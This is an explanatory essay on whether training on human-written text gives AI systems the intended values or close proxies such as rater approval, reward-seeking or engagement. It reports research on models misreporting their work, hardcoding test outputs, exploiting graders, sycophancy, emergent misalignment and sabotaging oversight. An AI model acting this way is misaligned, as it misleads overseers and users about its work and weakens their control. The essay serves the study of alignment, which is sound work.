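# Does training on human data give AI systems human values, or only close proxies for them?

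## What does it mean for an AI's goals to land near human values?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text, most of it written by people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude began as models of this kind, which their developers then trained further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. This further training relies heavily on human judgement. People write sample answers, choose between answers, and draft the standards that other programs use to choose between them.

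AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what their developers want. An older worry in the field was that an AI would have goals no human would recognise, and the stock example is an AI that turns the universe into paperclips. An AI that learns from people could instead acquire a goal that is recognisably human but still wrong, such as pleasing whoever is asking. Researchers disagree about how often training produces such near misses and how much they would matter.

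Developers aim at something narrower than human values in general. Raschka's *What does it mean to align an LLM* makes this point about InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe later chatbots inherited. OpenAI worked on instruction-following, truthfulness and toxic language in one product, and "human values" could mean more than those measurable targets. The *intended goal* is whatever the developers want the system to pursue, such as being truly helpful and honest, whether or not they want the right thing.

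### From text predictor to assistant

The first phase is *pretraining*, in which developers train a neural network to predict text without specifying what it should value. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers feed it an enormous body of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word or piece that actually came next.

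*Post-training* turns the predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with what Raschka calls instruction finetuning: each example pairs a request with a desired response, and the same next-word training makes that response likelier when a similar request comes along. After that come comparisons. A *rater* reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Since no company can pay people to read every answer a model produces in training, developers fit a second network, the *reward model*, to the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the usual formula turns a difference in scores into a predicted choice:

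$$P(\text{rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A lead of one point predicts that raters will choose answer A about 73% of the time, a lead of three points about 95%.

Then the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, which limits how much it can change to raise its score. In newer systems, the score often comes from an automatic test that checks whether code runs, or from another language model that grades work against a written rubric. In all these variants, the algorithm adjusts the weights based on the score, so what the developers hoped the score would stand for affects the model only through the score itself.

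### The small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its companion page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, argue that this procedure is very unlikely to produce a safe superintelligence. One of their arguments, the small-target argument, is that a mind could have almost any goal, and flourishing people are of no use for achieving most of them. Only a tiny share of possible goals would leave people alive and free if a system far more capable than humans pursued them, so a goal that isn't aimed very precisely is almost certainly a bad one. *IABIED Book Review*, a 2026 assessment of the book, compares this to a lottery: we can expect a bad goal without predicting which one, just as a player can be sure of losing without knowing which number will win.

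The basic reply to arguments that count possible goals is that training does not pick goals at random. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay, addresses a narrower version, about AIs that fake good behaviour to gain power, but the reply covers any argument of this kind. The essay applies the same counting to arithmetic. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with four-digit numbers. The functions that get those 992 right and most of the others wrong outnumber the functions that add correctly by a margin too large for standard software to compute. By counting alone, we would expect the network to fail on new sums, but it got them right. The essay also cites an experiment in which researchers searched for bad solutions. The network that ordinary training found scored 98.5% on new cases. Very close to it, the researchers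 found others that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored under 53% on new cases, where guessing would give 50%.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to explain a second problem with counting. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is one third if the chord joins two random points on the rim, one half if its midpoint is picked at random along a radius, and one quarter if its midpoint is picked at random anywhere inside the circle. Similarly, "random goal" has no meaning until someone specifies how the goal is chosen. A reader objected that friendly goals make up a tiny share under nearly any way of counting, unless someone builds friendliness into the count. The essay's author replied that hardly any of the possible genomes for creatures smarter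 than a mouse would code for legs, yet evolution readily produces legs.

What matters, then, is the *goal prior*: how likely a training process is to produce each possible goal, before counting which goals the feedback rewards. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likens the whole process, loosely, to updating a belief on evidence:

$$P(\text{goal after training}) \;\propto\; \text{goal prior} \times \text{how well the goal scores in training}$$

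Developers can shift the first factor. At the AI company Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in its grading but contained no demonstrations of it. They found that this training could increase or decrease the behaviour, though they call the result preliminary.

The reply rules out the uniform draw but doesn't establish which goals are most likely under the goal prior. The addition experiment is poor evidence on that question because its test problems were of the same kind as its training problems. A proxy that matches the intended goal on every ordinary case would also pass such a test.

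### Three claims that need separate evidence

Getting from "training does not draw at random" to "training on human data makes AI safe" takes three further claims. The first is that the system's goals fall in the region of human concepts, so that it pursues something people have a word for, such as approval, tidiness, winning or being useful. The second is that, within this region, they fall on the intended goal. The third is that a goal within the region does little harm even if it isn't the intended one.

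An assistant that wants approval above all else supports the claim that an AI's goals land among human concepts, but refutes the claim that they land on the intended goal. The first claim is also less reassuring than it sounds, since spite and cruelty are human concepts too, and human writing is full of both. Someone might also expect training to miss the intended goal most of the time but not worry, because they think near misses do little harm.

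Yudkowsky and Soares doubt all three claims, but they dispute the harmlessness claim even if an AI's goals do land in the region of human values. They imagine an AI that picked up a preference for "free people getting what they want" as one among millions. It might grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Their view that losing even one human value could spoil the future is called value fragility. They present these scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts, and the scenarios assume an AI powerful enough to impose its interpretation on everyone.

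### The neighbours

A *proxy* is something that usually, but not always, goes along with the intended goal. Pursuing a *nearest proxy* produces the same behaviour as pursuing the intended goal in almost every training case. Five candidates come up often in discussions of chatbots and coding agents.

Two of the five cases in the table are documented, and the other three are invented. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a safety researcher's months of work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly on long tasks whose results are hard to check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies versions of an OpenAI model saved partway through reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

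| Neighbouring goal | Why it usually matches being helpful | A case where the two part |
|---|---|---|
| Rater approval | Raters mostly prefer correct, clear answers | A rater without legal training prefers a confident misreading of a contract to a correct reading full of caveats |
| Apparent helpfulness | Finished work tends to look finished | Redwood Research describes Claude Opus 4.5 skipping large parts of a research project and not mentioning it in its report |
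| User engagement | People come back to tools that help them | A user says it is late and they should sleep, and the chatbot brings up a gripping new topic |
| The reward itself | Graders mostly reward what developers want | Højmark and colleagues show a model that returns 4 when the user wants a random odd number, because a stray note says the grader rewards even ones |
| The letter of the instructions | People mostly say what they mean | Told to make every test pass, a coding agent writes the expected outputs into the program |

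The odd-number case is useful because it distinguishes between goals that nearly always lead to the same behavior. A model that wanted to please the user would return an odd number, as would one that followed instructions to the letter or one that only wanted to look competent. Of the five goals, only seeking the reward itself would lead a model to return 4.

Of the five, engagement has the least evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it excessively flattering. That autumn, a teacher lecturing at UC San Diego attributed the flattery to the same cause as Instagram and TikTok feeds, which show people more of what they have liked. The comparison does not show that any chatbot has the goal of keeping people in conversation.

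Flawed grading can favour a nearby goal over the intended one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a hypothetical coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. Some of the tests contain mistakes. An agent that cares only about passing the correct tests will earn less reward than one that also passes the mistaken tests and does what the reward model scores highly. Only a strong prior toward the intended goal could make up for this difference.

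### Two kinds of distance

"Near" can mean that two goals nearly always lead to the same answer in training, or that little is lost when a system pursues one of them hard instead of the other.

Researchers have a standard measure of the first kind for reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's *accuracy* as the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward $r^*$:

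$$\text{accuracy} = P_{(y,y')\sim D}\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(y)-r(y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r^*(y)-r^*(y'))\big]$$

The result depends on $D$, the collection of pairs. Benchmarks use a fixed collection, but in reinforcement learning the reward model scores whatever the assistant writes at that point in training, so a reward model that does well on a benchmark may be less accurate on those responses.

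A toy example with ten requests shows how much the two distances can differ. For each request, the assistant chooses between two drafts. Nine requests are routine (fix this function, convert this recipe), and a rater can tell the careful draft from the sloppy one. In the tenth, a user asks whether a business plan will work, and one draft is frank while the other is flattering. At first, the assistant isn't skilled enough to write a fifth kind of draft, one that is polished but false.

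| Requests | Draft | Good done to the user | Rater approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Careful | 8 | 8 |
| 1 to 9 | Sloppy | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | Frank | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | Flattering | 2 | 9 |
| 1 to 10, later on | Polished but false | 0 | 10 |

At first, over ten requests, a system that pursues the user's good picks the careful draft nine times and the frank one once, for 80 points of good. A system that pursues approval also picks the careful draft nine times but picks the flattering one on the tenth request, for 74 points, so the user loses 7.5% of the possible good. If both systems then become skilled enough to write the polished, false draft, the first ignores it and still delivers 80 points. The second picks it every time and delivers none, though its goal hasn't changed. This would happen even if the tenth request were left out and the two systems made identical choices in training.

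A system can also be far from the intended goal in how often it disagrees, yet close in how much value it loses. Suppose a system favors brevity and so picks the wrong draft on six requests out of ten, but each wrong draft scores only a tenth of a point lower than the right one. The system loses less than 1% of the value.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues measured both distances in real language models. For the second, they measured how much a model trained on the proxy improved by the true standard, then divided that by the improvement from training on the true standard itself. A ratio of 1 means that training on the proxy loses nothing. In the toy example, a starting model that picks between the two original drafts by coin flip delivers 54.5 points. Pursuing approval among the original drafts then gives a ratio of (74 − 54.5)/(80 − 54.5), or about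 0.76. With the false drafts available, the ratio is about −2.1, which means that pursuing approval leaves the user worse off than the coin flip would.

Nobody has access to the true standard of human preference, so Wen and colleagues built a stand-in. They trained ten reward models, each on human choices with a different share flipped at random, then treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as proxies. A proxy's accuracy correlated with the outcome at 0.75 when the system picked the highest-scoring of several answers and at 0.64 under reinforcement learning, but proxies of similar accuracy led to quite different results. Under reinforcement learning, the most informative comparisons were between top-ranked and middling answers. This fits the toy example, where agreement matters most on the kinds of answers that training moves the model toward. These correlations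 may well make real proxies look better than they are, because random flips are a fairly mild flaw, whereas a rater's weakness for flattery always biases choices in the same direction and a model can learn to exploit it.

An AI system can fail badly at what people want without plotting against them. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and selects the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. If it generates enough plans, the one it selects might have staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate. The essay offers this as a reason not to expect cunning plots from such a system, which seems right as far as it goes, but the patient would still not get the surgery.

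### Knowing what people value, and being moved by it

A model can represent human values without acting on them, much as a swindler can understand a victim's hopes without caring about them. The 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* estimates the odds of each separately. It gives about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values and, if they did, only a 10 to 20% chance that later training on human feedback would make the system pursue those values.

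The essay gives the lower figure because any record of what people want is itself a proxy. The hopeful case requires feedback that is good enough to point the system towards its existing concept of human values, but too noisy for the system to work out how the feedback was produced and aim at that instead. The author was not sure that any feedback could meet both conditions. The numbers are one person's guesses, made before chatbots were in wide use. Since then, the first step has come to look more likely than 70%, because current models can explain why a lie would hurt someone, but this isn't evidence for the second step.

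Redwood Research's account gives an everyday example of the gap between human values and a close proxy. Claude Opus would stop a task early and present it as complete. When asked directly whether it had carried out the full instructions, it would typically admit at once that it had not. The model therefore had this information, or could easily recover it, but its report did not reflect it. According to the account, it is unclear whether the model was clearly aware of this while writing the report. Either way, a model's answers to questions about right and wrong are weak evidence of what it will do on a long task when nobody is questioning it.

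### What "goal" means for a bundle of habits

The argument does not require a goal to be written down anywhere inside the network. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation towards X as whatever pushes the system towards actions it expects to lead to X. The essay offers this as a model for predicting behaviour and makes no claim about the system's internal workings. Even "close every bracket you open" can count as a motivation under this definition, and one system may have hundreds, some active only in particular settings.

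*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* goes further and holds that goals are only our way of sorting patterns of behaviour. It borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about a frog that snaps at flies. Nearly every small black dot the frog sees in its pond is a fly, so is it after flies or dots? The essay answers that no further fact settles this, and that a system which behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is aimed at the right thing in every sense that matters. That conclusion depends heavily on the words "likely to meet", because the two descriptions make different predictions if someone flicks a lead pellet past the frog. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* similarly argues that several quite different motivations lead an AI to the same top-scoring behaviour in training, so the reason to tell them apart is what they lead to afterwards.

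Researchers can partly test whether a model is acting from habit or pursuing a goal more flexibly. They can change the circumstances so that the old behaviour no longer serves the supposed goal, then see whether the behaviour changes. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 essay, applies this test to the overselling that Redwood Research describes. Claude Opus will readily agree that a particular user hates inflated reports, and then write another one. A system intent on satisfying the user would stop, so the essay interprets the overselling as a reflex left over from training. Højmark and colleagues got the opposite result with the OpenAI models they studied, whose behaviour shifted when the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader. Habits and flexible goals probably both exist, perhaps within one model.

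An AI whose goals are a bundle of habits can be near human values in some situations and far from them in others. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions an experimental Anthropic model that cheats its grader when writing code but behaves well in conversation. Someone who had only chatted with it would have thought it close to what its developers intended.

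## Why would training on human text put goals near human concepts?

Predicting the world efficiently requires many of the concepts that people use, and predicting what people write requires some understanding of those people. Both are reasons to expect an AI trained on human writing to end up with goals that people have words for. The alignment researcher John Wentworth made the first argument in 2020. Three researchers at Anthropic made a version of the second in February 2026, about characters rather than people.

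### Why a predictor has a concept of "tree"

Wentworth's argument in *Alignment By Default* begins with a computer that simulates every molecule in a forest. The simulation would predict everything that happens to the trees, but no part of it would represent a tree. To find a tree in the simulation, someone would have to supply a rule for which molecules belong to it. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of people would likewise contain their values without any part representing them. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a usable concept of trees or values.

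Real neural networks do have concepts like "tree", though. In some of them a single neuron, or a single direction in the network's *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing an input), tracks whether there is a tree. Wentworth's explanation is that they are far too small to follow every molecule, so they have to work with summaries. Most facts about a tree make no difference a short distance away. For example, random motion in the air drowns out any effect the exact position of a molecule in the bark might have on an observer. A *natural abstraction* is a summary that keeps everything about an object that matters far away, and it stays much the same whatever distance we count as far. It depends mostly on the world, so quite different learners should arrive at it. One reader of the essay pointed out that human brains and image-recognition networks both have a concept of a tree,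 and that neither has a concept of "head or thumb but not any other body part".

Human values are less obviously natural in this sense, because they look like a collection of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replies that trees are biologically messy too, yet the concept "tree" still summarises what matters about them from a distance. He argues that "human" works the same way and includes what people value, much as "tree" includes branching. On this basis, he gave 70% odds that human values have a simple representation. His largest source of doubt was how natural abstractions behave, and another large one was whether they are the right way to think about the question at all.

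Wentworth later narrowed the claim in replies to readers. He was fairly confident only about the things people's values refer to: we care about trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields. He was much less confident about the values themselves, because cultures disagree about values far more than about what counts as a tree. Even the narrower claim gives a reason to expect an AI's goals to concern people, money, code or praise rather than some arrangement of molecules, though it leaves open what the AI would want for the people.

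Concepts can shape goals because post-training starts from the pretrained network. If someone who doesn't speak your language points at two power outlets in turn, you assume they mean power outlets and don't consider "places to keep a screwdriver away from", which fits just as well. Feedback could similarly attach a goal to a concept the network already has, provided the feedback doesn't also reveal how raters make their choices. Natural selection couldn't do this with genetic fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of it.

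### A cast of characters

In a story that a pretrained Claude model helped to write, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, a model has to represent what each character wants and knows. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining leaves a model able to simulate a wide range of such characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional villains and the robots of science fiction. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, which they call the Assistant, and users mainly talk to this character. They credit earlier versions of the idea going back to 2022.

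If their account is right, training a model to give a certain answer should make it more like the sort of character who would give that answer, even in ways unrelated to the answer.

The best-known support comes from Betley and colleagues, who further trained GPT-4o on ordinary programming requests paired with code that contained security holes. According to Nature Asia's summary of the study, which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it answered that humanity should submit to AI. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. On Marks and colleagues' account, a person who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's code is probably malicious or at least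 careless, so the training makes the model more likely to act like such a person. The wider misbehaviour doesn't appear when the requests explicitly ask for insecure code, which fits this account because writing it is then just doing what was asked. The same reasoning applies to an odder result, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began to state that the United States has 38 states, as though it were the nineteenth century.

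Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that the effect doesn't depend on code. Training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also produced it, as did reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The reinforcement learning result is the most informative, because the grader supplies only a number for each answer. That is very little information to learn general malice from, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may draw on something already present in the model. The effect was narrower in a more realistic experiment, in which models learned to exploit flaws in the grading of real coding tasks. Those models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

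Assistants also do things that developers had no apparent reason to reward in training. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that, while running a vending-machine business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blazer and tie. In another case, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model went on to give the goal as making paperclips. Its training is unlikely to have favoured paperclips, but they are the stock example of an alien goal in human writing about dangerous AI. The model could have copied the idea from there. These are hand-picked anecdotes, and an assistant that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" looks much less like a person. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to limited skill at simulating the character.

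Researchers have also found evidence inside the networks. They can split a network's activations into *features*, directions that each respond to a recognisable subject, and then strengthen or weaken one while the model writes. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that responds, in ordinary text, to quotes from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained versions. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features fade during that retraining, and that strengthening some of them restores good behaviour. Earlier work that Marks and colleagues cite found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the models before post-training, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble an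 assistant.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined when such directions form in OLMo-3, a model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. Directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding these early directions to the finished assistant's activations still made it more evil or more sycophantic. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) showed that a pretrained model's activations on a set of test questions help to predict how misaligned its answers will be after narrow retraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can detect emotion in the activations of pretrained models as accurately as in those of finished assistants. Marks and colleagues caution that, in all such work, researchers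 may find features that survive from pretraining easier to interpret than features that post-training creates, which would make post-training appear to reuse more of the pretrained features than it does.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates the features behind emergent misalignment, and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Models trained on those human-written documents did not reliably become misaligned, but models trained on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. This counts against the simple theory that reading about villains makes a model villainous. It fits better with persona selection, since a cruel answer given in the Assistant's role is evidence about how the Assistant behaves, unlike a story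 about a warlord.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises doubts about emergent misalignment itself. Its experiments reproduced the effect, but seemingly minor properties of the training data changed it greatly. Models appeared to recover almost at once after a few good examples, but no longer did when the researchers corrected for differences in answer length. The paper also finds little evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. The behavioural effect still seems real, since *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports it in four model families, the newest being Qwen3.5. There is weaker support for the explanation that a single villain inside the network causes it.

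### How much of the system is the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On one view, the network is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the character it simulates. On the opposite view, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask.

One of their experiments is evidence against an entirely neutral simulator. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a dice problem, a type of task that the model prefers, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's own words, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, its pretrained counterpart typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. They leave two explanations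 open: the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes, or the network itself may have acquired preferences.

They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which the network learns a simple switch between characters. They expect the switch's goal to be easy to guess from the training, so it would most likely be some proxy that the grader rewards. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to maximise user engagement. The switch might try out different characters and keep whichever one holds the user's attention. None of the characters would want engagement, and each might be sincere, but the whole system would pursue it. Someone who studied only the characters would miss this goal.

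Heavier reinforcement learning could make goals of this kind more common. Programs that started from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games, so this type of training can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from human characters. Marks and colleagues think today's assistants are different because adapting an existing character is a simpler way to earn reward than building something new. Evolution similarly reshaped the same forelimb bones for many purposes. Much longer post-training would make something new more likely, and so might tasks that suit no human character, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data. Marks and colleagues' impression is that their account became no less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they haven't measured this and think the account could still become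 much less useful.

### The flatterer is a human character too

Most of this evidence supports the claim that an AI's goals will fall among human concepts. None of it favours the intended goal over similar ones, such as pleasing people instead of helping them, because human writing is full of those too. It includes salesmen's pitches, courtiers' flattery, student essays padded for the examiner, and job applications that feign enthusiasm. To predict a sales pitch, a model has to distinguish what the customer wants to hear from what would help.

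Applying the rule that a goal's chance is proportional to its prior times its score in training, the odds between the intended goal and, say, approval are

$$\frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{approval})} = \frac{\text{prior of intended}}{\text{prior of approval}} \times \frac{\text{score of intended}}{\text{score of approval}}$$

If human text makes helpfulness and approval each a thousand times more likely as goals than they would otherwise be, both become more likely relative to making paperclips, but the odds between them don't change. Human text favours the intended goal over nearby goals only if it raises the intended goal's prior probability by a larger factor.

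Sycophancy can show whether a neighbour is available before raters express any preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three small open models through each stage of training. In one test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The pretrained models sided with the user about 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Training on sample answers raised this to between 80% and 92%. Across three sycophancy tests and all three models, the versions trained only on sample answers were already at least 92% as sycophantic as the versions later trained on preferences between answers. That later stage raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

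These numbers are weaker evidence about human text than they appear. Other language models wrote much of the sample-answer data, and those models had already learned from people's preferences, so rater approval could have entered through them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace it. The 72% figure avoids this problem but has another possible explanation. A pretrained model continues documents, and when a document opens with someone's life story and opinions, the most likely next opinion may be that person's own.

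Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate two behaviours that are both called sycophancy. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 saved versions of open models, sometimes adding a line in which someone claimed that a particular answer was right. Every pretrained model shifted toward the claimed answer, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source, which looks more like weighing evidence than flattery. They then tested how the models responded when the user objected to their answer without offering a reason or another answer. The pretrained models mostly kept their answers, and every post-trained version gave way more often than its pretrained original. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as shaky ones.

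Earlier studies disagree about whether pretrained models are sycophantic, and Yao and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to differences in what the studies measured. Their results, together with the early sycophancy direction that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found, suggest that a model learns the concept of a flatterer in pretraining and that later training makes the Assistant act like one. Learning the concept this early doesn't by itself make a model more likely to flatter, since it also needs the concept to recognise and avoid flattery.

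A less obvious neighbour of human values is what people say they value. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, an essay from November 2025, Wentworth says a person's values are the things they find themselves yearning for when they imagine them. He contrasts these with "goodness", the messages people pass on about what others ought to value, which range from not stealing to respecting one's elders and not picking one's nose. Some readers objected to the division. One counts helping sick friends among their values but feels only annoyance at the thought of driving across town with the groceries. Another pointed out that a norm can sink in until it becomes a real desire. Whichever side is right, a good predictor of text needs both concepts. A eulogy or a mission statement depends much more on what people profess than on what they yearn for. Raters' choices and written standards are also things that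 people express, so a model could fit them by tracking what people profess.

Human writing increasingly discusses even the graders used to train AI, such as raters and reward models. Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier chatbots ends up in the pretraining data of later ones and appears to influence how they behave. A model trained on text about graders doesn't have to learn by trial and error that there is a grader to please.

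### One concept or many?

Another objection is that there is no single concept of "human values" for a network to learn. A reader of *Alignment By Default* distinguished two meanings of the phrase. One is whatever an ideal philosopher would endorse after very long reflection, which the reader doubted they could recognise even after seeing ten examples. The other is what people mean when they use the words. A language model will certainly learn this second concept, but it is full of contradictions, and the reader didn't want to live with an AI that maximised "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the term.

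Experiments support part of this objection. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked people and language models to rate sentences for morality and for grammar. The moral ratings of three open models that the researchers examined closely matched people's, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98. But morality also affected the models' other judgements. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water in villages. Most of the open models made this mistake, but the closed ones did not. When the task was to judge the prices of objects, morality affected the ratings of both open and closed models. Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings followed the morality of the scene far more closely than the real price.

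However, models can tell some values apart. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) describes separate directions for separate values in a Llama 3 model. The direction for achievement corresponds to words such as "perseverance", and the one for hedonism to words such as "indulge" and "treats". So networks probably learn many value concepts but separate some of them differently than people do.

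This doesn't defeat the argument for concentration, because developers mostly aim at honest help, and honesty and helpfulness are both ordinary words. But honest help is a harder target than some nearby goals, such as approval, because it involves several concepts rather than one. It also requires a way to choose between them when the honest answer is unwelcome or when a user asks for something that would hurt them. Human writing contains these concepts, but people disagree about how to weigh them.

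The full combination may also be rare in human writing. Marks and colleagues mention traits that an AI ought to have but that seldom appear in fiction, such as being comfortable with humans switching it off, or being able to work with many copies of itself. Flatterers and salesmen appear much more often. For the rarer traits, the goal prior could well favour a neighbouring goal until someone writes characters who have them.

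## If the intended value and a proxy both fit the training data, which one wins?

Human writing describes both helpers and flatterers, so a pretrained model can represent both "what is good for the user" and "what raters approve". On most requests, post-training feedback can't distinguish between these goals, because the same answer satisfies both. If that were true of every training case, the prior over goals would alone determine which one the model learned. But raters make mistakes, and some of those mistakes follow a pattern. A fairly small number of patterned mistakes can outweigh a very strong prior toward the intended goal.

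### How fast predictable errors use up a head start

A learner might weigh two theories of how raters choose between answers. Under the goodness theory, raters pick the better answer, apart from random slips. Under the approval theory, they pick the answer that appeals to them, which is usually but not always the better one. After seeing the raters' choices, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update its odds between the theories. It multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of those choices under one theory divided by their probability under the other.

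Suppose raters prefer the worse answer in 5% of comparisons, always for a predictable reason, such as favoring confident answers on subjects they can't check. The approval theory then predicts every choice with probability 1. The goodness theory can't predict which comparisons will go wrong, so it treats the errors as noise and gives the better answer a 95% chance every time. Each comparison in which raters prefer the better answer multiplies the odds of the goodness theory relative to the approval theory by 0.95, and each error multiplies them by 0.05.

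It is easier to add these losses up in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. An ordinary comparison costs the goodness theory 0.074 bits and an error costs it 4.32, so the average is

$$0.95\log_2\frac{1}{0.95}+0.05\log_2\frac{1}{0.05}\approx 0.286\ \text{bits per comparison}$$

If the goodness theory starts with a 20-bit advantage, or odds of about a million to one, evidence at 0.286 bits per comparison cancels that advantage after about 70 comparisons. Those 70 would contain three or four errors on average, which would supply about three quarters of the evidence. Raising the starting odds to a trillion to one only doubles the number of comparisons needed, to 140.

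Real raters are less consistent. Suppose they err half the time when one answer flatters them, which happens in a recognisable 5% of comparisons, and never elsewhere. The approval theory then does no better than a coin flip on the flattering cases, so it needs 1 bit for each, or 0.05 bits per comparison overall. Under the goodness theory, the errors are patternless and occur at a rate of 2.5%, which takes 0.169 bits per comparison. The approval theory therefore gains about 0.119 bits per comparison, and the goodness theory's 20-bit head start lasts for about 169 comparisons.

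| Raters' errors | Cost to the goodness theory (bits per comparison) | Cost to the approval theory | Gap | Comparisons that cancel a 20-bit head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, fully predictable | 0.286 | 0 | 0.286 | 70 |
| Half the time on a recognisable 5% | 0.169 | 0.050 | 0.119 | 169 |
| 5%, at random | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 | No number is enough |

Random errors penalize both theories equally, so they never favour approval, however many there are. Predictable errors count against the goodness theory even when they are very rare. Among 100,000 comparisons, a single predictable error penalizes it by about 18 bits, even if the learner assumes exactly the right rate of noise, which would leave it narrowly ahead. Two such errors would penalize it by about 34 bits and eliminate its lead.

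The 20-bit figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one for any model. It can be interpreted as the length of the list of weaknesses you would add to the concept of a good answer to describe the raters. Each yes-or-no detail on the list takes about one bit. "They fall for confidence when they can't check" is a short list, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing already has most of the concepts it uses, so the true head start could be well below 20 bits.

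### Learning the labeller instead of the strawberry

Yudkowsky gave the reasoning behind this arithmetic in a 2016 page, *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. He imagined teaching an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal, with one person showing it objects and another pressing a button to label them. The labels depend on the person pressing the button as well as on the objects, so the best predictor of the labels has to include a model of that person. If a wax strawberry fools the labeller, "things this person calls strawberries" fits the labels better than "strawberries" does.

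In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applies the point to human feedback. He describes raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best explanation of their ratings is a psychological one that also predicts the errors. Because the errors can be described compactly, including them adds few bits to the explanation. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written conversation between Tyre and Wentworth about this item on the list, gives an everyday example of a regular error. Wentworth spends 95% of a theme park visit in queues, but they make up only about 30% of what he remembers. Anyone who rates the day afterwards will therefore tend to overrate it.

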